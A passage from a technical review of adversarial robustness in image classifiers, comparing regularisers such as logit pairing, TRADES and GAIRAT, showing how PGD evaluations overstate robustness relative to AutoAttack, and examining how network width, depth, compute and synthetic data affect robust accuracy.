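Small gradients alone are still poor evidence of robustness. On an undefended 50-layer residual network, 10-step PGD failed on 0.25% of images. The average L1 norm of the gradient was 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the rest, yet AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%. Zero loss on the images where PGD failed would explain both the small gradients and the failure.

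Recent work such as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still uses AutoAttack as the standard test. According to the 2024 results, input-gradient regularisation is an alternative to adversarial training for networks with smooth activations that needs less compute but gives slightly less robustness. The evidence at ImageNet scale comes mainly from one Swin network and one residual architecture, so the most useful next test would be to replicate the results on other transformers, using attacks designed against the penalty.

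## Regularisers added to adversarial training

Weight decay and gradient penalties work without adversarial examples. Another group of regularisers depends on them. An attack alters each image during training, and a penalty compares the network's outputs on the original and the altered version. The loss has the general form

L( f(x), y ) + β · D( f(x), f(x′) )

where f(x) is the network's output, x′ is the altered image, D measures the difference between two outputs and β sets the weight of the penalty. If x′ were always the most damaging perturbation within the budget, a small penalty would mean that no allowed change affects the output much. In practice, x′ is whatever a short attack finds. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the output stable, or by distorting the loss surface so that the attack gets stuck at a harmless x′. The penalty is equally small in both cases. A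 later test with PGD resembles the training attack, so it is likely to get stuck too.

Ordinary adversarial training also risks gradient masking, as label leaking under FGSM shows. Training with PGD mostly avoids this, but masking has reappeared in several methods that compare the model's outputs.

### Logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed three penalties in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the squared distance between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version. Clean logit pairing does the same for two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Only adversarial logit pairing needs an attack during training, so the other two need much less computation.

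The main result for adversarial pairing was on ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images gave 3.9% accuracy under attack, and adding adversarial pairing raised this to 27.9%. The attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted. Making a model predict one particular wrong class is harder than making it predict any wrong class, so accuracy under targeted attacks overstates robustness to untargeted attacks.

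The success of clean pairing on MNIST and SVHN surprised Kannan and colleagues. Making the logits of a three resemble those of a seven has no obvious connection with robustness. They suspected that the penalty worked by keeping logits small, so they tried logit squeezing. Small logits also make zero loss less likely, so if the robustness scores were inflated, something other than zero loss must have inflated them.

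Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network released with the published code. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack left 0.6% accuracy and produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack left 0.1% accuracy. Plots of the loss around individual images showed a bumpier surface than that of an ordinary network, and PGD needed more steps to increase the loss. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The retest shows that the released network is not robust, but it only casts doubt on the published 27.9%.

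Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three penalties on several datasets. They searched for the best step size and number of steps, then ran PGD from many random starts. On MNIST, the standard attack took 40 steps from one start, and the strongest took 200 larger steps from each of 10,000 starts. On CIFAR-10, the standard attack took 10 steps from one start and the strongest 400 steps from each of 100. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

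| Training | MNIST, standard | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Clean loss with adversarial pairing | 96.0 | 88.9 | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| Half adversarial training | 95.6 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| Half adversarial training with pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
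| Full adversarial training | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Full adversarial training with pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |

Clean pairing and squeezing lose almost all their apparent robustness when the attack uses many starts. The number of starts matters because the loss surface has many local maxima, and for some images nearly every start leads to one where the classification is still correct. If each start succeeds with probability 0.001, a single start misses the adversarial example 99.9% of the time, while 10,000 independent starts all miss it about 0.005% of the time. The output-based attack SPSA did not expose the problem, as a single run left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy.

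Adversarial pairing did better, but its benefit under the strongest attack depended on the training it was added to. When half the training loss came from clean images, pairing added 1.6 points on MNIST under the standard attack and 1.7 under the strongest. On CIFAR-10 it added 3.2 points under both. With full adversarial training, pairing added 1.4 points on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10 under the standard attack, but under the strongest attack it lowered accuracy by 2.3 and 0.3 points. Pairing may help only when the network would otherwise see too few attacked images.

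These differences are small given that the test set has only 1,000 images, which puts a margin of error of about two points either way on each accuracy. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one, so accuracies may have been too low to show larger differences. The results give some support for replacing part of adversarial training with adversarial pairing, but no support for using pairing to improve on full adversarial training.

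### TRADES

A clean loss combined with adversarial pairing is close to the design of TRADES, which became a standard baseline for adversarial training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the error rate under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. Lowering one can raise the other. In one example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between intervals of width ε. A classifier that follows the intervals exactly has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because every input has an adversarial example within ε. A classifier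 that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error.

Both parts count mistakes, which gradient descent can't minimise directly, so TRADES replaces them with smooth losses:

L( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and p(x) is the set of class probabilities that the network assigns to x. TRADES compares probabilities, whereas logit pairing compares logits. The training attack in logit pairing raises the loss on the label, but in TRADES it raises the penalty itself, so it pushes the output on x′ away from the output on x, whatever the correct class.

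The attack can't start from the original image, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when x′ = x, so its gradient there is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the image before the first step.

The weight β controls the balance between the two kinds of error. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer residual network, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 44.68%. At β = 5, clean accuracy was 81.72% and accuracy under PGD was 50.64%.

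The main comparison used a 34-layer wide residual network with β = 6. It kept 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. A thousand steps lowered the figure only to 56.43%, which looks like good evidence that the attack had converged. When Croce and Hein tested the network with AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 53.08%. Cross-entropy PGD with an adaptive step size accounted for about a third of that drop, and changing the loss to targeted DLR accounted for nearly all the rest. Running more steps of the original PGD attack would not have revealed the drop. The other attacks in the original paper did not reveal it either, because they were weaker than PGD on this network. DeepFool left 61.38% accuracy, and the paper's version of Carlini-Wagner left 81.24%.

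An overestimate of about three points is normal for adversarial training. TRADES also won a 2018 competition on TinyImageNet, where fooling it took perturbations 11.41% larger on average than fooling the runner-up. Masked gradients alone cannot explain that result, because attackers saw only the predicted class and had no access to the network's gradients.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

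The published TRADES network is one training run, and other runs can behave very differently. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a budget of 8/255. They used β = 3, 256 images per weight update (the batch size) and a learning rate of 0.1. After each epoch they measured validation accuracy under 10-step PGD, and they kept the version of the network with the highest score. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of two runs that differed only in the random seed:

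| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| Adaptive PGD, cross-entropy | 23.93 | 19.24 |
| Adaptive PGD, DLR | 21.28 | 18.85 |
| FAB | 21.67 | 19.20 |
| Square Attack | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 20.27 | 10.42 |

The unstable run is more accurate on clean images, and its robust accuracy is 4.31 points higher under PGD but 9.85 points lower under AutoAttack. Choosing between these runs by PGD would therefore select the less robust one. The same mistake can happen within a run, because choosing the epoch with the best PGD score favours epochs in which PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist. The gradient-free Square Attack finds far more adversarial examples on the unstable network than any gradient attack does, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

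To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. They trained ten networks with each combination of settings. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten:

| β | Batch 512, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
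| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A weak penalty, a small batch and a high learning rate all make instability more likely. A setting with no failures in ten runs may still be unstable, since one that fails a quarter of the time would produce ten good runs in a row about 6% of the time. Overestimates below the 8-point threshold count as regular, although 8 points is large for networks with accuracies of 20% to 30%.

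Instability also seems to depend on the number of classes. With a batch size of 256, one of six CIFAR-10 runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. On TinyImageNet, two of three were unstable at β = 1 and all three at β = 3. The published CIFAR-10 network used β = 6, a setting at which none of the CIFAR-10 runs was unstable.

These runs kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual. Most researchers lower it during training, and that helped at β = 3 but not at β = 1. The averages of three CIFAR-100 runs at each weight, in per cent, were:

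| β | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Unstable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.73 | 28.80 | 4.82 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 58.60 | 28.49 | 22.86 | 0 of 3 |
| 6 | 55.72 | 29.40 | 24.40 | 0 of 3 |

The penalty weight makes almost no difference to robustness measured with PGD, so the lowest weight looks best because it gives the highest clean accuracy. AutoAttack shows that choosing this weight loses nearly all the robustness. Any study that uses PGD to tune a regulariser's weight can make this error, even if it doesn't compare methods.

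### Why the training attack fails

Li and colleagues followed the instability through training with a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the point x′ where the attack stopped. For an L-infinity budget,

FOSC(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

The first term is the largest increase in loss that any allowed perturbation could cause if the loss were linear with gradient g. The second is the increase from the attack's own perturbation under the same assumption. A large difference means the attack stopped when it could still have increased the loss. But the measure is also zero when g is zero, so it can detect a jagged loss surface but not the zero-loss failures common in ordinary training.

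In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102. Accuracy on attacked training images jumped towards accuracy on clean ones and at times exceeded it, so at those times the training attack was making images easier to classify. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights spiked, while the gradient of the clean loss stayed fairly steady.

In a more direct test, Li and colleagues changed only the training attack. They kept the TRADES loss but generated x′ with ordinary PGD, which raises the loss on the label. The large overestimates disappeared, with average accuracies of 24.22% under 10-step PGD and 19.98% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was 50.26%, about three points lower than in regular TRADES runs. The penalty alone is therefore not enough to cause the failure, which arises when the training attack maximises the same difference that training then minimises.

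Li and colleagues based their remedy on runs that recovered by themselves. In one of them, FOSC fell almost to zero at epoch 142 while clean training accuracy briefly dropped, apparently because an unusually difficult batch had caused a large change in the weights. If FOSC exceeds a threshold after an epoch, they trigger such a change deliberately by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also do not keep any version of the network whose FOSC is above the threshold.

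With the same seeds that had produced unstable runs, adding noise and rejecting versions with high FOSC raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of regular runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50%. These averages do not separate the effect of the noise from that of the rejection, though FOSC returned to normal after the noise in the plotted run. Adversarial weight perturbation, an existing method for smoothing the loss surface, increased instability, and all ten runs were unstable at each of β = 1 and β = 3.

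### Weighting images by how easily PGD fools them

Some methods change how much each image contributes to the loss. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT, gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, and it estimates their distance by counting PGD steps. If PGD needs κ steps to fool the network on an image, out of at most T, the weight is

w = ( 1 + tanh( 5 · (1 − 2κ/T) ) ) / 2

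With T = 10, an image that the network already misclassifies has a weight of 0.99995. The weight is 0.98 if PGD needs three steps to fool the network, 0.02 if it needs seven, and 0.00005 if it fails. An image on which PGD fails because of masking therefore has almost no effect on training, so training does little to correct the failure.

Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, compared GAIRAT with five other methods on a 34-layer wide residual network. MART adds a TRADES-like penalty to adversarial training and weights it more heavily for images that the network classifies with low confidence. HAT adds to TRADES a second penalty on images that it has moved twice as far as the attack did. ARoW, their own method, weights the TRADES penalty by how badly the network does on the attacked image. The CIFAR-10 accuracies,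 in per cent and averaged over three runs, were:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no regulariser | 87.02 | 57.50 | 53.98 |
| GAIRAT | 85.44 | 67.27 | 46.41 |
| MART | 83.17 | 57.84 | 51.84 |
| TRADES | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 |
| HAT | 86.98 | 56.81 | 54.63 |
| ARoW | 87.65 | 58.38 | 55.15 |

GAIRAT leads plain adversarial training by 9.77 points under PGD but trails it by 7.57 points under AutoAttack. With the same change of attack, MART goes from slightly ahead of plain training to 2.14 points behind, while TRADES and HAT go from slightly behind to slightly ahead. Excluding ARoW, the three methods that score highest under PGD score lowest under AutoAttack, and their order is reversed.

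The size of the error also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, GAIRAT trailed plain adversarial training under PGD, at 30.55% against 32.27%, and trailed it by more under AutoAttack, at 24.19% against 28.66%. MART compared better with other methods there than on CIFAR-10, scoring 29.68% under AutoAttack, above both TRADES and HAT. ARoW came first on both datasets under AutoAttack, but it led the next method by only 0.52 and 0.74 points, and its own designers ran the comparison.

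### Published defences under AutoAttack

The 2020 tests by Croce and Hein cover a wider range of regularisers and use networks that the original researchers mostly supplied themselves. The table shows a selection for CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. Two entries, plain adversarial training and adversarial training with early stopping, have no special penalty:

| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack | Change |
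|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 36.64 | −23.96 |
| Adversarial training, early stopping | 58 | 53.42 | −4.58 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 53.08 | −3.35 |
| Local linearity penalty | 52.81 | 52.84 | +0.03 |
| Metric-learning penalty | 50.03 | 47.41 | −2.62 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.04 | −3.00 |
| Curvature penalty | 41.4 | 38.50 | −2.90 |
| Jacobian penalty with a second network | 15.5 | 0.26 | −15.24 |

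Feature scattering falls from first place to seventh, and the other seven keep their order. So most of the ranking was correct, even though the reported accuracies were too high. The advantage of TRADES over the adversarially trained network shrinks only slightly, from 9.39 points to 9.04.

Unequal testing exaggerated the lead of TRADES over the local linearity penalty, which keeps the loss close to linear around each image. The penalty's original evaluation used a version of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, more computation than AutoAttack needs, and the reported accuracy was correct to within 0.03 points. TRADES, which was tested less strongly, appeared to be 3.62 points better, but its lead is only 0.24 points when both methods face the same attack.

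Feature scattering generates its training examples by separating the network's internal features on clean and attacked images, and combines this with label smoothing. Naseer and colleagues suspected that the label smoothing was causing masking, although the masking it caused in their own one-step training was much weaker when the training attack took ten steps. The failure would also be easy to miss with the 8-point rule from the TRADES experiments. Accuracy was 64.42% under adaptive PGD with cross-entropy and 59.12% under Square Attack, a difference of only 5.30 points, but it was 37.29% under the targeted DLR attack. A gradient-free attack that does only slightly better than PGD is therefore weak evidence that PGD is working.

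The Jacobian penalty uses a second network to make the classifier's gradients look like natural images. PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2.06%, so the original 15.5% reflects an attack that was too weak, and the attack's loss function hardly needed changing.

### Differences that no attack can correct

A sound attack can establish that one network is more robust than another, but not the reason for the difference. AutoAttack confirms that the TRADES network is about nine points more robust than the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that little of this gap comes from the TRADES regulariser. When they trained networks with and without it on the same architecture, TRADES was ahead by 0.33 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. Adversarial training without a regulariser reached 53.98%, nearly ten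 points above the 2017 network, while TRADES gained only 1.23 points over its published version. The older comparison mixed the effect of the regulariser with two years of improvements in training.

Early stopping is one of those improvements. In adversarial training, accuracy under attack on new images often peaks partway through and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020 that stopping plain PGD training near the peak worked about as well as many of the regularisers proposed since 2017. Results under AutoAttack are consistent with this. Their early-stopped network had 53.42% accuracy, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, although the two networks come from different training set-ups and a gap of 0.34 points is too small to rank them.

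When the baseline has trained for too long, a regulariser that only delays overfitting can seem to add robustness. Stopping both networks at their best epoch removes that advantage, but it requires a reliable way to find that epoch. The unstable TRADES runs show that PGD alone is not reliable enough.

Weight decay causes a similar problem. Pang and colleagues reported in 2021 that small differences in weight decay, which papers on adversarial training often overlook, can change robust accuracy by more than a new method adds. If a new regulariser is tested with a better weight decay value than its baseline, the regulariser gets credit for both effects, and the combined gain will still appear under AutoAttack. Pang's group also found, according to Naseer and colleagues, that moderate label smoothing improves robustness and too much reduces it. ARoW includes label smoothing and the standard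 TRADES loss does not, so part of ARoW's 0.84-point lead over TRADES may come from the smoothing rather than the new weights.

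## Width, depth and compute in adversarially trained networks

Zero loss explains most of the false advantage that standard attacks gave wide networks in ordinary training. It matters much less in adversarial training, which tends to keep logit margins small. When Lee and Chandrakasan repaired PGD, the accuracy of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell by only 0.76 points. Size comparisons should therefore be more reliable for adversarially trained networks. However, Mądry and colleagues compared only two CIFAR-10 networks in their 2017 experiment, and found a gap of 2.1 points. Later researchers trained networks of many more sizes and used stronger attacks.

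### Depth and width under strong attacks

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 networks to find out which choices in adversarial training matter. They used wide residual networks, which are named by depth and relative width. WRN-28-10, for example, has 28 layers, is ten times as wide as the basic design, and has 36 million parameters. Their largest network, WRN-70-16, has 267 million.

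To study size, they combined four depths with three widths. They trained each combination on CIFAR-10 alone and again with 500,000 extra photographs that a classifier had labelled. The training attack was 10-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. For each setting they trained two networks, stopped each at its best epoch and kept the one with the higher validation score. They then tested it with AutoAttack's adaptive PGD, using both the cross-entropy and DLR losses, and with MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn. On two published networks, this combination gave accuracies within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's. The results, in per cent, were:

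| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 | Width 10, extra images | Width 15, extra images | Width 20, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80 | 51.79 | 51.78 | 58.41 | 59.81 | 59.90 |
| 34 | 51.18 | 51.12 | 52.91 | 58.52 | 59.61 | 60.90 |
| 40 | 51.89 | 52.18 | 53.19 | 59.47 | 60.44 | 60.97 |
| 46 | 52.02 | 52.74 | 53.24 | 59.40 | 60.56 | 61.14 |

The largest network in the grid has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest. Its accuracy is 2.44 points higher without the extra images and 2.73 points higher with them. Ten training runs of the smallest network varied by about 0.25 points, so chance cannot explain the overall trend, but it could explain the order of neighbouring entries.

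Higher clean accuracy accounts for only part of the gain. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, the smallest network still classified 59.9% correctly under attack and the largest 61.0%. With the extra images, the shares were 64.2% and 66.4%. In the 2017 comparison, this share was lower for the wider network.

Depth helped more than width for a similar amount of compute. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 take about the same time to train and have nearly the same number of parameters, but the deeper WRN-46-15 was 0.96 percentage points more accurate under attack without the extra images and 0.66 points more accurate with them.

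### How the attack's error varies with size

Gowal and colleagues also combined their best choices (TRADES, a smooth activation function and an average of the weights over training) and tested the resulting networks with both 40-step PGD and the stronger combination. This makes it possible to check whether PGD overestimates large networks more than small ones. The table gives the larger network's lead, in percentage points:

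| Training images | Networks | Lead under PGD | Lead under stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 over WRN-34-20 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 and extra images | WRN-70-16 over WRN-28-10 | 3.08 | 3.11 |
| SVHN | WRN-34-20 over WRN-28-10 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

PGD overestimated the accuracy of these networks by 0.9 to 3.3 points, but the overestimate was almost the same for both networks in each pair, so the stronger attacks changed the larger network's lead by at most 0.24 points. In Lee and Chandrakasan's ordinarily trained networks, by contrast, fixing the attack reduced the widest network's lead by 9.73 points.

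The errors cancel less well when the networks differ in training method. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with MART and the extra images. Its accuracy was 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger attacks. Their own network of the same size, also trained with extra images, had an accuracy of 67.16% under 40-step PGD and 65.87% under the stronger attacks. A researcher who relied on PGD would have preferred the MART network, although it was about five points less robust. Gowal and colleagues call this an extreme case, and one network is not enough to tell whether size contributed to the masking.

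### Clean accuracy and stability

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, count an image as robust if the network classifies it correctly without an attack and no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer. Perturbation stability is their term for the share of all images that meet the second condition, whether or not the network's answer is right.

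They trained 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 using TRADES, with three runs per setting, and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. They varied the width and also the penalty weight β. The table shows the usual β of 6 and then the best β for each width, with results in per cent:

| Width | β | Clean accuracy | Stability | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
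| 5 | 6 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78 | 71.92 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59 | 72.00 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |

With β fixed at 6, wider networks have higher clean accuracy but lower stability, and the widest network does slightly worse under attack than the middle one. With the best β for each width, stability is about 72% in every case, and the widest network is the most robust. Using the same β throughout would have suggested that width stops helping after 5.

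Wu and colleagues infer from the falling stability that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations. Their figures only partly support this, because stability also counts mistakes that the attack leaves unchanged. Subtracting accuracy under attack from stability gives the share of these stable mistakes, which at β = 6 is 21.52% for the narrowest network and 13.07% for the widest. The widest network is less stable overall because it makes fewer stable mistakes. Among images classified correctly before the attack, the widest network kept the correct answer slightly more often than the narrowest (63.8% against 62.7%).

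The vulnerability is clearer under plain adversarial training, where the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack fell from 62.1% at width 1 to 58.5% at width 10. Wu and colleagues rewrote the adversarial loss as the clean loss plus a weighted penalty for how much the attack increases that loss. A weight of 1 gives plain adversarial training. Raising the weight to 2 increased the widest network's accuracy under PGD from 50.12% to 55.78%, while the narrowest network did best at a weight of 1.25. They tried no weight above 2, so the best value for the widest network may be higher.

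They also ran three other attacks, which reversed the order of widths 5 and 10 at β = 6. Width 10 was 0.27 points behind width 5 under PGD, but ahead by 0.88 points under Carlini-Wagner, 0.55 under FAB and 0.85 under Square Attack. Accuracy was higher under PGD than under FAB by 3.61 points at width 1, 2.37 at width 5 and 1.55 at width 10. PGD therefore understated the benefit of going from width 1 to width 10, which was 6.31 points under PGD and 8.37 under FAB. In ordinary training, PGD overstated the benefit of width.

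PGD also exaggerated the benefit of a larger penalty. Raising β from 6 to 18 at width 10 added 2.06 points under PGD, 1.38 under FAB, 0.55 under Carlini-Wagner and 0.40 under Square Attack. But the larger penalty did better at width 10 and the smaller one did better at width 1 under all four attacks.

Researchers don't tune β for each width mainly because of the compute required. Trying six values took 72 GPU-hours at width 1 and 192 at width 10, so earlier researchers tuned β on a small network and reused the value on large ones. Wu and colleagues propose tuning β on a very narrow network, recording the ratio of clean loss to penalty at the end of training, and adjusting β while training a wider network to keep that ratio. For width 10, this took 50 GPU-hours in total and settled on a β of 16.43. The network scored 54.73% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for the published TRADES network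 of the same size, although Wu and colleagues also used a different learning-rate schedule.

### Where the parameters are

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether robustness depends on where a network's parameters are as well as how many it has. The standard WRN-34-10 processes an image in three stages of five blocks each, and most of its parameters are in the last stage. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, trained all 125 resulting networks on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, and ranked them by accuracy under 20-step PGD.

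The standard network, with 46.16 million parameters, came 45th with 51.43% accuracy. The best network had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and reached 54.03% with 22.19 million parameters. All of the top five had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Reducing the relative width of the last stage from 10 to 4 also helped, raising accuracy from 52.04% to 54.28% and cutting the network to 17.05 million parameters. Removing blocks from either of the earlier stages reduced robustness.

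Luck may explain part of the best network's lead, since the best of 125 networks is likely to be one whose training happened to go well. The standard network's accuracy differs by 0.61 points between two of the experiments. But luck is unlikely to explain why all of the top five networks have a small last stage.

These rankings rest on PGD alone. Huang and colleagues used AutoAttack on a smaller set of networks, including two of nearly equal size. One is a uniformly widened WRN-34-12 with 66 million parameters, and the other is a redesigned version with 68 million, wider early stages and a narrower last stage. The table gives the redesigned network's lead on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, at each network's best epoch:

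| Training | Lead under PGD | Lead under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 2.26 | 0.85 |
| TRADES | 1.65 | 1.63 |
| MART | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Extra images | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The redesign remains ahead in every row, but its lead shrinks by more than half under plain adversarial training. The search over 125 networks used the same training method, so the differences in that search may also be too large.

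Since the two networks are about the same size, the comparison shows that the placement of parameters matters, but not that a smaller network can be more robust. An 11-layer VGG network provides better evidence that it can. Cutting the network from 9.23 to 5.83 million parameters raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.84% to 40.65%. A similar change to a DenseNet added only 0.20 points. In a third pair, based on a network designed by automated search, the smaller version also seems more robust, but the pair's AutoAttack results are identical to the DenseNet's to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

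Once the proportions were right, widening the whole network still improved accuracy under PGD, but by less each time. Accuracy was 50.90% with 1.07 million parameters, 54.07% with 4.27 million, 54.99% with 17.05 million and 55.35% with 68.12 million. The finding that more parameters do not always help therefore applies mainly to parameters added to the last stage.

### Diminishing returns to compute

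Larger networks also cost more to train, and the compute might do more good elsewhere. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. These covered every combination of four sizes (36 to 266 million parameters), two activation functions, two losses, five numbers of training attack steps, and two training schedules, with and without a million synthetic images. They counted the arithmetic operations in each training run, divided the range into 19 bins and took the best accuracy under AutoAttack in each bin. To these they fitted

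accuracy = 50.86 × (compute)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which would take a network from 55% to 56.3%. A hundred times as much would take it to 57.6%. The exponent is rounded to a single digit, so the gain from the first tenfold increase could be from 0.6 to 1.9 points. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

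The formula describes compute rather than model size, because training with more epochs or more attack steps also uses more operations. Accuracy depended heavily on the loss function and on whether training averaged the weights when there were no synthetic images. Adding synthetic images made those choices matter less and the number of parameters matter more.

Gowal and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With their combined recipe and no extra images, increasing the network from 186 to 267 million parameters raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.34 points. With extra images, increasing it from 36 to 267 million raised accuracy by 3.08 points. The starting sizes differ, so the gains are not directly comparable, but both studies suggest that a large network needs more data to benefit from its size.

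### A law for size and data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of size and data. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once, so more training meant more data. The images came from generative models of varying quality, as measured by FID, a score for how far a set of synthetic images differs statistically from real ones, where 0 is perfect.

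One of their three fitted laws is

L = A / Nᵃ + B(F) / Dᵇ + E(F)

Here L is the TRADES loss on the attacked test set, N the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F the FID. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss due to limited data. The third, E(F), remains however large N and D become. Poorer images raise the last two terms through

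B(F) = B · (1 + F)^q and E(F) = E · (1 + F)^p

They estimated A, B, E, a and b from 40 runs with the best generator, then p and q from runs with three others. The law also predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit.

Training compute C in their set-up is approximately 7,822 × N × D operations. If the budget is fixed, doubling the network halves the number of images that it can train on. Substituting D = C / (7,822 N) into the law and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best size:

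a · A / Nᵃ = b · B(F) / Dᵇ

At this point, a small proportional increase in N lowers the first term by as much as the matching decrease in D raises the second. A larger network would lose more from the reduced data than it would gain from its size. The best N grows as C to the power b/(a + b), and the best D as C to the power a/(a + b). With high-quality images, they estimated these powers at 0.48 and 0.52, so with four times the compute, the best choice is a network about twice as large, trained on about twice as many images.

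They fitted the law to results from 40-step PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which usually gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack. If that gap grew with N, the law would overstate the benefit of size. The gap was nearly constant in the pairs that Gowal and colleagues tested, which suggests that any distortion is small. The form of the law is a more serious limitation. The term A / Nᵃ can only fall as N grows, so the fit cannot show cases where extra parameters do harm, such as those that Huang and colleagues report.

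### Larger networks at the same cost

The networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained at the recommended sizes did well under AutoAttack:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, an earlier record holder | 267 million | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | about 365 million | 73.71% |

The parameter count for WRN-94-16 is an extrapolation from the shallower networks of the same width.

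WRN-82-8 had the same compute budget for training as the earlier record holder but fewer than a third as many parameters, so it could process about 3.4 times as many images. Its accuracy was 0.90 points higher. With a test set of 10,000 images, the margin of error on each network's accuracy is also about 0.9 points, so the lead is not certain. But even if the two networks are equally accurate, the earlier record holder was too large for its budget. Among networks of other sizes trained with this budget, accuracy under AutoAttack again fell as size increased.

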